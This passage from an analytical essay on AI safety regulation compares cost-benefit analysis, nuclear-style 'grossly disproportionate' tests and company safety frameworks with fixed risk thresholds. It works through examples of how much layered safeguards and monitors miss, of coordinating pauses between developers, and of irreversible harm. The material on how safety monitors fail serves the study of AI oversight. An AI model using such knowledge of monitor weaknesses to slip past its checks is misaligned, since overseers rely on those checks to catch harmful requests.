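In 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the Act, as Nail (2025) recounts in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. In November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended asking what is "proportionate" instead. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed essentially the same wording, so the firm is not a neutral commentator.

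The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) complains that the nuclear industry spends a lot on very small gains in safety. It objects to guidance that aims to limit the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites to 0.02 millisieverts a year, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 from all sources. It argues that this leads regulators to impose upgrades with no health benefit, and that delays to nuclear power harm the climate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation believes it has no legal authority to weigh such wider national benefits, and the government wants to give it that authority. A strict test for AI safeguards could have a similar drawback if it delayed medical uses of AI.

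The government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. The wider programme was running late by September, when only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress (Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). The definition could matter a great deal for measures in the middle range. If "proportionate" meant that costs should not exceed benefits, the corrected monitor would go from compulsory to optional.

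There is still a good argument for a factor above 1. The company knows more about the risk than the regulator does, pays for the precaution and usually suffers only part of the harm, so its estimates will tend to favour doing less. A factor of 2 or 3 offsets this bias only roughly, because nobody derived the factors from the size of companies' errors.

### Thresholds that leave out cost

Many AI developers have adopted a different rule, at least on paper. Their safety frameworks describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, typically by naming capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 of these frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They describe how such a rule should work:

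1. The company states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity.
2. It chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on an evaluation, and a standard that its safeguards must meet once a model shows that sign.
3. It explains why meeting the standard keeps the risk below the stated limit.
4. If it can't meet the standard, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

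Cost is not a factor in these steps. Suppose a framework says that once an agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself, its safeguards together must miss no more than 2% of harmful requests. The existing safeguard misses 10%, so the developer has to add another. If the developer adds the monitor, which also misses 10%, and the misses are independent, the joint miss rate falls to 1%, which meets the standard. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 5.5%, and the developer has to find a better safeguard or pause.

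The correction for overruns therefore does not change what this rule requires, but the correction for overlap can decide whether the company may release its model. Evaluation errors also matter more, because an ambiguous result like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol can leave it unclear whether the rule applies.

Actual frameworks fall well short of this design. Stelling and colleagues scored them on 65 weighted criteria, with results from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic and a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. The scores involve judgement and measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. The benchmark is also demanding for a young industry, though a company that copied its peers' best practice on every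 criterion would have scored 54%.

Legal penalties for breaking these commitments are small so far. California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that considered only a single fine would rather pay it than spend $45 million on the monitor.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which had the highest score in the review, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still halted some work that year, but outsiders can rely less on a pause the company chooses to make than on one its rules require.

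The cost-benefit argument for the change is that a pause by one company costs money and prevents little harm if attackers can simply switch to a rival's model. But every company can reason this way. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, a pause would cost each of them $50 million, and $160 million of harm will follow if either model stays available. A company that pauses alone loses $50 million and prevents no harm, but if both pause, they prevent $160 million of harm at a combined cost of $100 million. Stelling and colleagues warn that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

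### Who should choose the threshold?

A company that sets its own threshold decides how much risk other people will bear. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, mainly with military uses of AI in mind. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. He associated autocracies with the alternative, in which officials add up the expected harm and the decision follows almost automatically.

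That criticism applies to mechanical cost-benefit analysis as well as to company thresholds. The UK government partly avoids it by requiring its appraisers to consider who gains and who loses, and effects that they can't express in money, as well as the ratio of benefits to costs. This lets officials take public values into account, but it also lets them overrule a result they find inconvenient.

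### Irreversible losses and losses to outsiders

Cost-benefit analysis can handle an irreversible loss if the appraiser includes waiting as an option. Suppose a new model would bring $20 million of benefit a year for three years, but has a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it brings no benefit and causes a permanent loss of $5 billion. A year of study would reveal whether it is dangerous.

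| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Never release | nothing |
| Release now | $9.4 million |
| Study for a year, then release if safe | $39.6 million |

An appraiser who compared only the first two rows would recommend releasing the model now. Being able to withdraw a dangerous model would change the decision, even though the chance of releasing one would be the same. If the developer could withdraw it in time to limit the loss to $500 million, releasing now would be worth more than waiting, at $54.4 million.

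This works only if the 1% is roughly right and a year of study would settle the question. Both assumptions may be false for the worst outcomes, which is where a threshold is most useful. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved their safety by learning from accidents, which doesn't help if the first accident is irreversible. A company that fixes its standard in advance is also less free to revise an estimate when a valuable release is waiting. However, a threshold can waste money, since it could force a developer to spend $45 million on a monitor for a product that causes almost no harm.

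When losses fall on outsiders, the choice of rule matters less than whose losses go into it. If the developer in the first example pays only a tenth of the harm, the corrected monitor is worth $2.7 million to it. A disproportion factor of 10 raises that to $27 million, which is still below the cost, so even a generous factor can't make up for leaving out other people's losses. Official appraisals can also leave out some losses. The UK government defines social value as value to UK residents, so a British appraisal would normally exclude an AI-assisted attack on hospitals abroad.

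British nuclear regulation combines fixed limits with cost-benefit analysis. The Office for Nuclear Regulation sets numerical limits above which it regards a risk as unacceptable, and a cost-benefit analysis can't justify exceeding them. Companies must also reduce smaller risks until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An AI regulator could similarly set fixed limits for irreversible harm and use a weighted comparison of costs for frequent losses such as fraud.

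Applying a limit on risk would still require an estimate of the risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Shulman and Thornley's method puts the risk from AI at a little under 0.6% per decade, or about six deaths a year for every 10,000 people, so Starr's limit would require reducing the risk whatever the cost. If Ord's figure for AI, on which that estimate rests, is ten times too high, the risk is already below the limit and the decision depends on the comparison of costs.
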